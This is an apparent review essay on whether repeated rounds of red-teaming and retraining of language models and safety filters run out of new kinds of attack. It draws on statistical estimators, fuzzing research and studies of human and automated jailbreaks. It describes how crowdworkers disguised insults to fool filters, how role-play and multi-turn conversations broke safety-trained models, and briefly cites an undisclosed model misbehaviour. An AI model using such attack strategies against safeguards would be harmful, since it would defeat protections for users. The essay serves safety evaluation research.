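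Suppose 200 successful attacks belong to 30 kinds, of which 12 occur once and 6 occur twice. The Good-Turing estimate is that 12/200, or 6 percent, of future successes will belong to kinds not yet seen. Chao1 gives a total of 30 + 144/12 = 42 kinds, so at least 12 are probably still missing. The attackers can expect to need about 17 more successes to find another new kind, or about 170 attempts if one in ten succeeds.

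The Chao1 estimate can change a lot when $f_2$ is small. If only one of the same 30 kinds had occurred twice, with 12 still occurring once, the estimate would be 102 kinds.

Both estimates also depend on how finely people divide attacks into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows how large this effect can be, although its data are pieces of text grouped by shared words, not attacks. Under a strict similarity rule, nearly every piece formed its own group, so the chance of a new group stayed close to 1 and the supply of groups looked endless. Under a looser rule, the same data gave limited totals, such as about 191 groups for one task and 550 for another.

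### Software testing as species discovery

*Fuzzing* is automated software testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and records crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey, with inputs as individual animals and the paths they take through the program's code as species. Because an input that crashes the program counts as a separate species, the chance of finding a new crash can be no higher than the chance of finding any new species.

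Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL for a week on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million, and by the Chao1 estimate, the fuzzer had found 77.6 percent of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, the estimated chance had fallen to about a tenth of that, the estimated share of paths found had risen to 97.9 percent, and no input had crashed the library.

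These estimates were much steadier than the time since the last discovery, the figure the fuzzer normally displays, which can change by a factor of thousands within minutes. But Chao1's estimate of the total was too low, as it tends to be. The counts at 24 hours imply about 5,200 paths, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

Böhme notes in a footnote that each such estimate applies only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. A different fuzzer might reach code that AFL never reaches. The estimators can therefore test whether a group of attackers has found nearly everything it can, but they can't test premise 4, that those attackers can find everything that remains.

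Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how many more machines it takes to find each further bug, using data from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Because a fuzzer generates inputs faster on more machines, they simulated extra machines by compressing the recorded times, assuming that coordination added no overhead. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. If every extra bug requires a doubling, ten extra bugs require 1,024 times as many machines.

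They give the example of a company that finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 100 times as many and finds five critical bugs. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find five more in a month. If attacks on language models followed the same law, this would support the second half of premise 5, that the remaining attacks are too costly to find, even if there were always more of them. But the law describes one fuzzer searching the inputs it can generate, and an attacker with a new idea may not need that many machines.

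### Why retraining and learning attackers break the assumption

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that each success is an independent draw from a fixed collection of kinds, but retraining changes the collection after every round. Suppose a red team pools its successes from five rounds, and eight of the 12 kinds that occur once come from round one. If retraining removed those eight, they can't occur again, so they will still count as kinds seen once however long testing continues. The pooled $f_1$ is then too high for predicting what the current model will do. If old failures have returned, the pooled figures can be too low, because a kind already in the records isn't counted as new even though it needs repairing again.

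Using only the latest round avoids the pooling problem, but that round tested the model before its latest retraining. To estimate the success rate for the model they intend to release, developers have to stop retraining and collect a new sample from that model.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for doing this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Developers want to check the estimate as testing goes on and stop when it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit is unreliable when used this way, because each extra check is another chance to stop on a lucky run. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit designed to hold at every step simultaneously, so developers can check it as often as they like. The limit applies to the chance that the next test will produce a new kind of failure, whereas $f_1/n$ in the example above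 applies to the next success.

They tried the procedure on 5,001 recorded sessions of AI coding agents working for real users. A language-model judge looked for failures, and the researchers grouped these into 538 kinds. The chance of finding a new kind in the next session began at about 15 percent. If every label was correct, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance had fallen below 10 percent. In another version, a less reliable labeller labelled most sessions, and the procedure used the original judge's labels, which the researchers treated as correct, only for a random selection. This version needed only 896 of the judge's labels, but 8,943 sessions. When failures are this varied, a few hundred attacks per round probably can't show that new kinds of failure are rare.

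The guarantee holds only if the chance of a new failure never rises. Li and colleagues note that if the chance could change arbitrarily between tests, past tests would provide no information about the next one. For a fixed system the chance can't rise, because every observed failure leaves one fewer to discover, but it can rise if a retrained model forgets an old defence.

Estimates of the remaining risk can also be too low when attackers learn. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it, so they become more likely to find a particular bug as the campaign goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. They found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimated the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An engineer relying on them might need to run a campaign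 orders of magnitude longer than expected to reach the estimated level of risk. Böhme's earlier paper, however, had reported reasonably low bias for the same fuzzer, despite its learning. Estimates may be too low for the same reason when a trained attacker model learns from its successes.

One proposed remedy is to wait until the benefits of learning have faded. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a claim that the estimates become reliable once $f_1$ has fallen to equal $f_2$. Neither the example with 12 singles and 6 doubles nor Böhme's image library after 24 hours (95 and 42) had reached that point. The claim is still unconfirmed because their paper, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, is a registered report, which describes experiments before they are run.

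Repetition also biases the estimate. Suppose one crowdworker produced 100 of the 200 successes in the example by refilling a template. Those 100 are closer to one draw than to 100 independent draws, and counting them as one raises the Good-Turing estimate from 6 percent to about 12 percent.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes repeated cycles of attack and retraining, which the researchers stopped when none of 227,944 attempts against one version of a model succeeded on the requests used for training. When $n$ independent tests all fail, a standard rule puts the success rate below $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, which here would be about 1 in 76,000. However, the total includes attempts in which the attacker produced no text, and attacks on the same requests are unlikely to be independent. The result is good evidence that those attackers could no longer supply training data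 from those requests, but it does not give a comparable limit for other attackers.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A round in which every attack fails can still show how close the attacks came to succeeding. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the five-hundredth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

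Their method forecasts the worst prompt in a large set from the worst prompts in a small one. For each prompt in the small set, they measure the elicitation probability $p$ and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above it. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line is

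$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b,$$

and extending it gives $Q(n)$ for sets much larger than the one tested. Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.06 percent, and one in 1,000 scores above −1, or 6.6 percent. The line predicts that one in 10,000 will score above 0, or 37 percent. A test with a few hundred prompts might produce no harmful replies, yet a user base sending tens of thousands would include people whose prompts worked regularly.

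Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that sought harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but may not match the probability of a useful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

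They also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget between a cheap attacker model and a more expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two choices differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

The method requires someone to name the behaviour in advance, so it can't reveal a new kind of failure. Jones and colleagues also assumed that prompts after release would come from the same source as the test prompts, and they note that real attackers adjust their prompts to the model. Within those limits, the method could help explain a falling success rate. If the highest elicitation probabilities also fall, retraining has weakened even the best of the current attacks. If they stay the same, it has mainly removed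 the weaker ones.

Several papers from 2026 develop the same approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures each prompt's risk with less computation and applies this method to 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases. Estimates from 30 percent of the prompts reliably forecast the worst cases in the other 70 percent. However, paraphrases of the same request can appear in both groups, which makes this test easier than forecasting for unfamiliar requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agents themselves so that a small sample of new tasks predicts their worst case in deployment well.

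*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an OpenAI method that runs a candidate model on real users' prompts and audits its replies before release. It reports that such an audit would have caught "calculator hacking", a previously unknown misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. Unlike a forecast for a named behaviour, an audit can find new kinds of failure. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that simulated deployment loses precision when events are sufficiently rare. Its own method provokes a rare behaviour, extreme consumption of computing resources, and then estimates how often a fixed set of reference prompts would produce it. Neither approach samples from attackers who change their methods after each repair, the population a red team most needs to know about.

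## Rounds of human attack on dialogue systems

Premise 1 is that later rounds bring failures of a different kind. To test it fairly, people must attack a model, developers must retrain it, and people must attack it again, with a record of what the attackers wrote each time. Among studies of dialogue, the 2019 experiment by Dinan and colleagues comes closest. Later collections of human attacks are mostly larger, but they tend to stop after one retraining step or report only how often the attacks worked.

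### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

Dinan and colleagues trained their first filter on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of which were offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the filter would mark as safe but that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each point, and the points had no cash value. Half the time, the interface suggested a topic, such as Gouda cheese or bowling, to keep the messages varied.

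Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the filter and ran two more rounds of the same size. From round two onwards, a message counted only if it fooled both the original filter and the latest one. This rule excludes attacks that work only because retraining has damaged the filter, although those would be useful evidence of forgetting. There can't have been many, because less than 1 percent of all submissions in rounds two and three fooled the latest filter but not the original.

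For comparison, the researchers asked crowdworkers for 3,000 offensive messages without giving them a filter to beat, and trained a control filter on these. After the three rounds of single messages, they ran a fourth in which workers continued a short conversation. The table compares the messages and the workers' success. The last two rows come from adding up the published categories of submissions.

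| | No filter to beat | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Conversation round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages containing profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Messages containing "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Workers' average score out of 5 | – | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 2.89 |
| Submissions that passed the original filter | – | 74% | 76% | 83% | 95% |
| Submissions that passed both filters | – | 74% | 31% | 18% | 77% |

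### How the messages changed

Most of the change in vocabulary came before any retraining. Workers nearly stopped swearing as soon as they had a filter to beat, and profanity fell only slightly after that. The difference between rounds two and three is three messages in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

The figures for "not" are harder to reconcile with premise 1. In the chat-filter example, the premise holds if writers stop using negation once retraining has taught the filter about it. But the use of "not" stayed level after the first retraining and almost doubled after the second, when the filter had already trained on two rounds of messages containing the word. Perhaps the filter had seen too few such messages. About 58 of the 1,000 messages in round one contained "not", and a fifth of each round went to validation and testing, so the filter trained on fewer than 50 from that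 round.

Counting the word "not" also misses the many negations that use other words. Annotators who read 100 messages from round one found negation in 23 percent, about four times the share that contained "not". The overall trend in negation across the three rounds could therefore differ from the trend in the table.

The annotators didn't know which messages came from workers trying to beat a filter. Compared with 100 control messages, the round-one messages used more figurative language (19 percent against 11), more often required knowledge of the world (14 against 8) and were more often sarcastic (6 against 3). One example of the knowledge required is that many cultures find it offensive to eat cats. These labels are the study's best description of strategies, but they cover only round one, so they show only how people first respond to a filter. For rounds two and three, the published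 comparison uses only word counts and message lengths, so there is little direct evidence that retraining drove workers to new strategies.

The control filter offers some indirect evidence, because nobody wrote messages to fool it. Of the 100 offensive test messages from each round, it caught 58 in round one, 20 in round two and 8 in round three. Messages from later rounds were therefore increasingly unlike the insults that people write when nothing stops them, but they could still have been subtler examples of the old strategies. The control filter also shared its Wikipedia training data, and probably some weaknesses, with the filters under attack, so a message that fooled the retrained filter was likely to fool the control filter too.

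### Why the scores fell

Workers' scores fell by almost two thirds in three rounds. The original filter, kept unchanged, checked every submission alongside the latest one. If the workers had become tired or careless, fewer of their messages should have passed the original filter, but the share that did rose from 74 to 83 percent, while the share passing both filters fell to 18 percent. This control is weaker than having a separate group attack the original filter, because a message written to beat the harder of two filters will often beat the easier one as well. Still, the result makes fatigue an unlikely explanation for most of the fall in scores.

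Another possibility is that the filter had become more suspicious of everything. Dinan and colleagues scored their filters by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged messages that are really offensive) and recall $R$ (the share of offensive messages that the filter flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores were:

| Test messages | Original filter | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Control filter |
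|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Round 1 | 0.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |

The zeros follow from the collection rule. The researchers kept only offensive messages that both the original filter and the latest one had marked as safe, so those two filters have zero recall, and therefore zero F1, on that round. The same rule explains the 32.1 in the bottom row. Workers in round three had to fool the original filter and the round-one filter's successor, but not the round-one filter itself. Almost any filter other than the two they were attacking would have caught some of these messages, so the score isn't evidence that the successor had lost the ability to catch them.

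On the Wikipedia comments, the score fell from 83.3 to 78.0 because precision dropped from 85 to 71 percent, even though recall rose from 82 to 86 percent. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the test, the original filter would raise about 140 false alarms and the final one about 345. The control filter, trained on just as many new messages, kept a precision of 82 percent, so the adversarial messages seem to have caused the drop. Part of the drop in workers' scores therefore comes from the filter flagging messages more readily.

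That can't account for all of it. The final filter flagged under 4 percent of the harmless Wikipedia comments. The filter that workers faced in round three, which had slightly better precision, caught 78 percent of the submissions that had passed the original. After retraining, the filter could distinguish many disguised insults from harmless messages.

Retraining seems to have helped less with each new round, though. The filter trained on round one caught 70 of that round's 100 held-out offensive messages. The equivalent figures for rounds two and three were 57 and 50. With such small test sets, the drop from 57 to 50 may be chance, but the drop from 70 to 50 probably isn't. Earlier gains held up, and the final filter caught 86 of the held-out messages from round one, five more than the filter before it.

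### A new kind of attack from a new task

The clearest new kind of failure appeared in the fourth round, when Dinan and colleagues changed the task. They showed workers part of a chat between two people and asked them to continue it with something offensive. The workers still had to fool both the original filter and the one trained on all three earlier rounds. Their average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89.

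Many of their messages were offensive only as replies. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult when the other speaker has just said that she likes to read. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is a fine answer to most questions, but it is cruel when someone has asked whether to hurt themselves. No number of single-message rounds could have exposed this weakness, because those rounds included no conversation to take into account.

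The two published measures of success in the fourth round are inconsistent. With two tries per point, a pass rate of 77 percent would give an average score of about 4.7, whereas the published score of 2.89 implies that around 35 percent of messages passed. The same calculation closely matches the published scores in the three earlier rounds, so one of the fourth-round figures may be wrong. Both are well above those for round three, so either one supports the conclusion that the task had become easier for the attackers.

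The repair required more than new training data. When the researchers gave a simple word-averaging classifier the preceding conversation as well as the reply, its F1 fell from 37 to 24. A classifier built on the BERT language model improved from 59 to 66 with the conversation included and marks showing which words belonged to the conversation and which to the reply. Without those marks, it gained about half as much.

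The experiment therefore supports a limited version of premise 1. Repeating the same task mostly produced messages that were harder for the filter, with weak evidence of new strategies. The researchers also chose to allow a different form of attack, which exposed a new weakness almost immediately. They might have stopped after round three, with scores still falling.

### From filters to chatbots

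*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) had crowdworkers try to provoke a chatbot into writing offensive messages, whereas earlier attackers had written such messages themselves to get past a filter. Conversations ran to 14 turns. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The collection, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations with ten chatbots, some of which had a filter that replaced offensive replies with a change of subject.

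A filter trained on the earlier data, including the messages that had fooled Dinan and colleagues' filters, scored 85.9 on that adversarial test but only 60.7 on the new conversations. Here too, a different form of attack exposed failures the earlier rounds had not covered. Training on the new conversations raised the score on them to 80.8.

Xu and colleagues then compared chatbots on 180 stored conversations from the collection. An unprotected chatbot gave acceptable replies 55 percent of the time. The conversation filter from the 2019 experiment raised this to 78 percent, a stronger filter trained without the new conversations raised it to 87 percent, and the filter trained on them raised it to 94 percent. In ordinary chat, this last filter changed the subject in only 0.3 percent of replies, compared with 2.6 percent for the stronger filter trained without the new conversations, so constant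 subject changes do not explain its higher score.

The study reports no attacks on the system after retraining. All 180 conversations came from attacks on six earlier chatbots, so nobody had looked for the new filter's own weak points. The study is good evidence that human attacks make useful training data. Because it stops after one round of attack and retraining, it provides little evidence about whether people would find something new in another round.

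Its findings about the attackers are more useful for interpreting repeated rounds. Workers improved with practice. The odds that independent raters would judge a chatbot's reply unsafe rose by about 15 percent with each additional message in a conversation, and by about 4 percent with each task a worker had completed. People who did well on their first task were also more likely to return. When Xu and colleagues' instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing, workers provoked more unsafe replies while writing fewer unsafe messages themselves. A success rate can therefore rise without any change in the model, and a later round may look more inventive because the instructions changed.

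### One retraining step at Anthropic

Ganguli and colleagues sent people back to attack models after safety training. Almost half of the attacks, 17,739, targeted a model with 52 billion parameters whose only protection was a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. At each turn, the attackers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained a scoring model on these choices and used it to build two kinds of safer assistant. One generated 16 replies and showed only the two that scored as least harmful. The other was trained by reinforcement learning to produce replies that scored as less harmful.

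The crowdworkers attacked both these assistants and the unimproved models, so this is a loop with one retraining step. The researchers assigned models at random and did not tell workers which one they faced, so worker fatigue should have affected the results for all the models about equally. By the workers' own ratings, the assistant that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to attack, though it tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

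Larger versions of the reinforcement-learning assistant were also harder to attack, but only when the researchers measured harm with the scoring model. They had trained the assistant to get good scores from that same model, so some improvement on this measure was expected. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Even where the average improved, both kinds of assistant still produced many harmful replies.

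The comparison between the unimproved models suggests that stored tests can overstate a model's safety. In the company's earlier work on fixed sets of prompts, the examples of good behaviour had substantially reduced toxic output. But when people could adapt their attacks in conversation, they were about as successful against the prompted models as against the plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than the live conversations. The 94 percent that Xu and colleagues measured on stored conversations might also have been lower if people had attacked the new filter directly.

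The collection is less useful for studying new kinds of failure than its size suggests. Reviewers labelled the topics of 500 attacks on the prompted model and 500 on the reinforcement-learning assistant, but the published counts combine the two, so readers can't use them to tell whether the attacks changed after retraining. The labels also describe kinds of harm, such as hate speech or violence, and a worker can use an old strategy to elicit any of them. The role-play attack that was missing from the crowd's data is more suggestive. Staff discovered it while attacking the reinforcement-learning assistant, and it exploited the assistant's helpfulness, because a model that readily follows instructions will also play a malevolent character when told to. Training for helpfulness may have made this weakness worse, but the researchers did not compare the assistant with the other models on role-play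 attacks.

### Longer loops at DeepMind and Meta

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a longer-running loop of attacks and retraining. The system, DeepMind's Sparrow, answered questions with the help of web searches and had to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Each attacker received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicts rule violations, trained Sparrow to avoid them, and sent the improved version back to the attackers.

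In the final evaluation, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of conversations, and for most rules its rate was much lower than the baselines'. The headline results compare the finished system with those baselines, not one round with the next. The attackers also worked from a fixed list of rules, so they were looking for known kinds of failure. Glaese and colleagues chose their rules mainly from existing research on harms, and say the list needs to grow substantially before real-world use. The results show that a loop with continual retraining can produce a model that people find harder to attack, but not whether those people would have kept discovering failures that no rule covered.

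Training did not improve Sparrow on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. One explanation Glaese and colleagues offer is that they limited the number of attacks on these rules to protect the attackers' well-being. Another is that Sparrow often found web pages that supported bad medical answers or stereotyped opinions. The first would be a practical limit on premise 4, that the attackers can find what remains, because developers may not want to ask people to look for some failures at length. The second illustrates how adding a capability, in this case web search, can give a model new ways to fail.

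Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives one of the few published measures of human effort across several rounds. Employees, contractors and outside companies attacked successive versions of the model over several months. Meta counted the prompts that produced a violating reply per person per hour:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{violating prompts}}{\text{people} \times \text{hours}}$$

For the version with 7 billion parameters, $\gamma$ fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the time one person needed to find a violating prompt rose from about 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

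Meta retrained the model between attacks, so this fall in successes per hour is direct evidence that repeated rounds can make human attacks slower to succeed. But each violating prompt counts the same, whether it uses a new strategy or repeats one from the previous month. If one in twenty violating prompts had revealed a new kind of failure throughout, finding a new kind would have taken 11 hours at first and 44 by the end. If attackers had found mostly new kinds towards the end, the rise would have been smaller, and the published figures are consistent with either case.

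Meta also tracked what share of the violating prompts from the previous exercise each new version resisted. This shows whether retraining fixed the collected examples, but not whether the model would resist other attacks of the same kind.

### Human and automated attackers

The Llama 2 chat models, which went through several rounds of human red teaming, were relatively resistant to automated attacks too. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for automated attacks and defences, found them among the most robust models it tested. Until then, they had also been the most resistant to GCG, an automated attack that needs access to a model's internals. The human red teaming may have contributed, but Llama 2's developers used other safety training as well, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects.

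Automated attackers still found failures that a fixed test had missed. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model produced no toxic replies on one standard set of prompts. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an attacker built on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that did produce them. The attacker could find more against a model without safety training, so the defences had made failures harder to find but had not removed them.

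*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could break models that resist automated attacks. Experienced red teamers at the data company Scale AI attacked four defences, all applied to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Developers had tested such defences mainly with automated attacks that send a single message, but the red teamers could hold a whole conversation. They had 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. Up to three people might try a request, each starting from scratch, and an attack counted as successful only if both human reviewers and a language model classified it as such.

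The table shows the share of requests on which each kind of attacker succeeded. The six automated attacks together count as succeeding on a request if any one of them did.

| Defence | Human red teamers | Six automated attacks together | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

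The study's headline finding is that people succeeded on more than 70 percent of requests against defences against which automated attacks had single-digit success rates. This is true of LAT and Cygnet, but people broke RR on about half the requests, and DERTA was already failing against automated attacks. The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, because the researchers at Scale AI could not run those attacks on a closed system. The researchers advise against comparing these figures directly with the human results.

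Even so, people did better than automated attacks against every defence, and their successful attacks took only 13 to 17 minutes on average. Cygnet looked more robust than RR under automated attack but was less robust against people. A developer who measured progress with automated attacks alone could therefore choose the defence that protects less against human attackers.

Nobody retrained the defences on the successful human attacks, so the experiment doesn't test repeated rounds. It bears on premise 4, because a team using only the six automated attacks could have seen its success rate against LAT or RR fall close to zero and concluded that little remained to find. Lack of domain knowledge also limited the human attackers. In a separate test, they tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge that researchers had attempted to remove from a model. They succeeded on 51 percent of 43 questions,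 compared with 26 percent for the automated attacks combined, but most of the human attackers had no technical background in biology. Li and colleagues at Scale AI suggest that effective attacks on highly technical knowledge might require specialists.

The experiment varied both the type of attacker and the number of turns. Humans had several turns of conversation, while machines had one message, so some of the humans' advantage probably came from the extra turns. Yu and colleagues' defender, trained on single messages, also failed on most requests that an automated attacker spread over a conversation, so machines can exploit this weakness too when designed to.

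By 2025, an automated attacker could also find strategies that people had missed, according to OpenAI, which trained one against its browser agent. Deciding whether the human campaign had become unnecessary would also require counting the strategies that people found and the automated attacker missed.

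## Rounds of human attack on reading and inference models

Reading and inference tasks give cleaner measurements of repeated rounds than conversation does, because a question about a paragraph usually has one right answer that other people can check, while people often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. An attack in these tasks is usually a harmless sentence or question that people understand but the model gets wrong. Researchers ran the main experiments around 2019 to 2021 on language models that are small by today's standards, mostly to get better training data or harder tests.

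### Success rates over three and four rounds

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds of attack on natural language inference models. They gave each crowdworker a passage and one of three labels (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither) and asked for a sentence that fit the label. If the model predicted the label correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in round one and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the sentences that had fooled the model. The verified error rate in the table is the share of all sentences that both fooled the model and passed this check.

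| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Average tries per verified example | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average seconds per verified example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The error rate more than halved after the first round, but Nie and colleagues had also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, in addition to retraining. On the round-one test sentences, all of which had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 54 percent before training on any adversarial examples and 69 percent after training on those from round one (guessing would score 33). Much of the fall may therefore come from the new model. The higher limit on tries can also lower the error rate, because workers who continue after five failed attempts to fool the model add more failures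 to the count.

Rounds two and three are easier to compare, since workers attacked RoBERTa in both. The overall success rate rose slightly in round three, when Nie and colleagues added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percent, but a verified example took no longer to write than in round two. Workers may have become quicker with practice, and Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder.

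In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds of attacks on a hate-speech classifier and retrained it after each round. Their 20 trained annotators tried to get hateful messages past the classifier and to make it flag harmless ones. The table gives the classifier's error rate on the messages they wrote.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
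| All messages | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Harmless messages | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Hateful messages | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the two labels for rounds one and four, but only the version above fits its other figures.)

Hateful messages got past the classifier slightly more often in the last two rounds than in round two, even though the top row looks like a loop of attack and retraining approaching its limit. The whole improvement between rounds two and three came from harmless messages. The rate for hateful messages rose partly because annotators wrote more of the subtle, implicit abuse that the classifier handled badly, which grew from 15 to 29 percent of hateful messages between rounds two and four. The error rate for open insults and threats barely changed over the same period.

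The annotators also had more help in each round. In round one they relied on their own ideas. In round two they received a list of weaknesses known from earlier research, in round three they drew on real hateful posts, and in round four each of them studied online communities hostile to a particular group. The error rate could stay level while the classifier improved and the annotators became better equipped, so its levelling off at the end is poor evidence that they were running out of ideas.

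On HateCheck, a separate set of 29 tests for hate-speech classifiers, accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first model to 95 percent for the last. The second model correctly classified 91 percent of the hateful messages but only 67 percent of the harmless ones, fewer than the first model had. Later rounds raised the score on harmless messages to 93 percent for the final model. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the list of weaknesses they handed out in round two overlaps with what HateCheck tests, and that a good score shows only that a model lacks the particular weaknesses tested.

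### Whether the attacks changed in kind

Premise 1 requires later rounds to produce different kinds of failure, and Adversarial NLI contains one of the few records of the kinds found in each round. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 successful examples from each round by the types of reasoning they required, with some examples receiving several labels.

| Reasoning required | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
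|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and quantities | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| Names, and what pronouns refer to | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Negation, comparison, cause and effect | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| Meanings of words | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| Wordplay and unusual phrasing | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Outside knowledge | 53% | 59% | 63% |

The mix of types clearly shifted. The share of examples that depended on word meanings rose by eight points between the first two rounds, which is unlikely to be chance in samples of this size. The steep drop in numerical examples is less certain, because the paper's text puts the round-three figure at 17 percent instead of 10, and the new passages probably contained fewer dates and ages than Wikipedia does. Every type was already present in round one, so the labels show that workers changed how often they used six broad approaches, but can't show whether anyone invented a new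 one. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later hand-labelled the full development sets under a finer scheme.

BERT's test scores are another kind of evidence, because nobody was trying to fool BERT after round one. Trained on ordinary data, it got 28.9 percent of the round-two test sentences right. Adding the round-one examples to its training raised this only to 32.6 percent, about the level of guessing, while adding the round-two examples raised it to 45.2 percent. BERT therefore learned something from the round-two examples that it had not learned from round one. This is partly a result of how the test was made, because a sentence was included only if it had fooled a model already trained on round one. Round two also supplied almost three times as many training examples, although Nie and colleagues found that data from later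 rounds was more useful even in equal amounts.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) studied the same issue without retraining between rounds. Crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, trying to make a model give the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the exercise with three models of increasing strength, all trained on the same standard set of questions. Workers beat BiDAF 59 percent of the time, BERT 47 percent and RoBERTa 44 percent.

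Workers in this experiment tried to write up to five questions per task that beat the model. The average task took 552 seconds against BiDAF, 722 against BERT and 686 against RoBERTa, so times were longer against the two stronger models but fell slightly from BERT to RoBERTa. Kiela and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that each valid example took longer to write as the models got stronger, but the published times are for whole tasks. Workers also wasted more of their effort on questions that other people did not answer as intended. When Bartolo and colleagues asked three other people to answer each test question, at least one gave the intended answer for 88 percent of the questions that had beaten BiDAF and 83 percent of those that had beaten RoBERTa.

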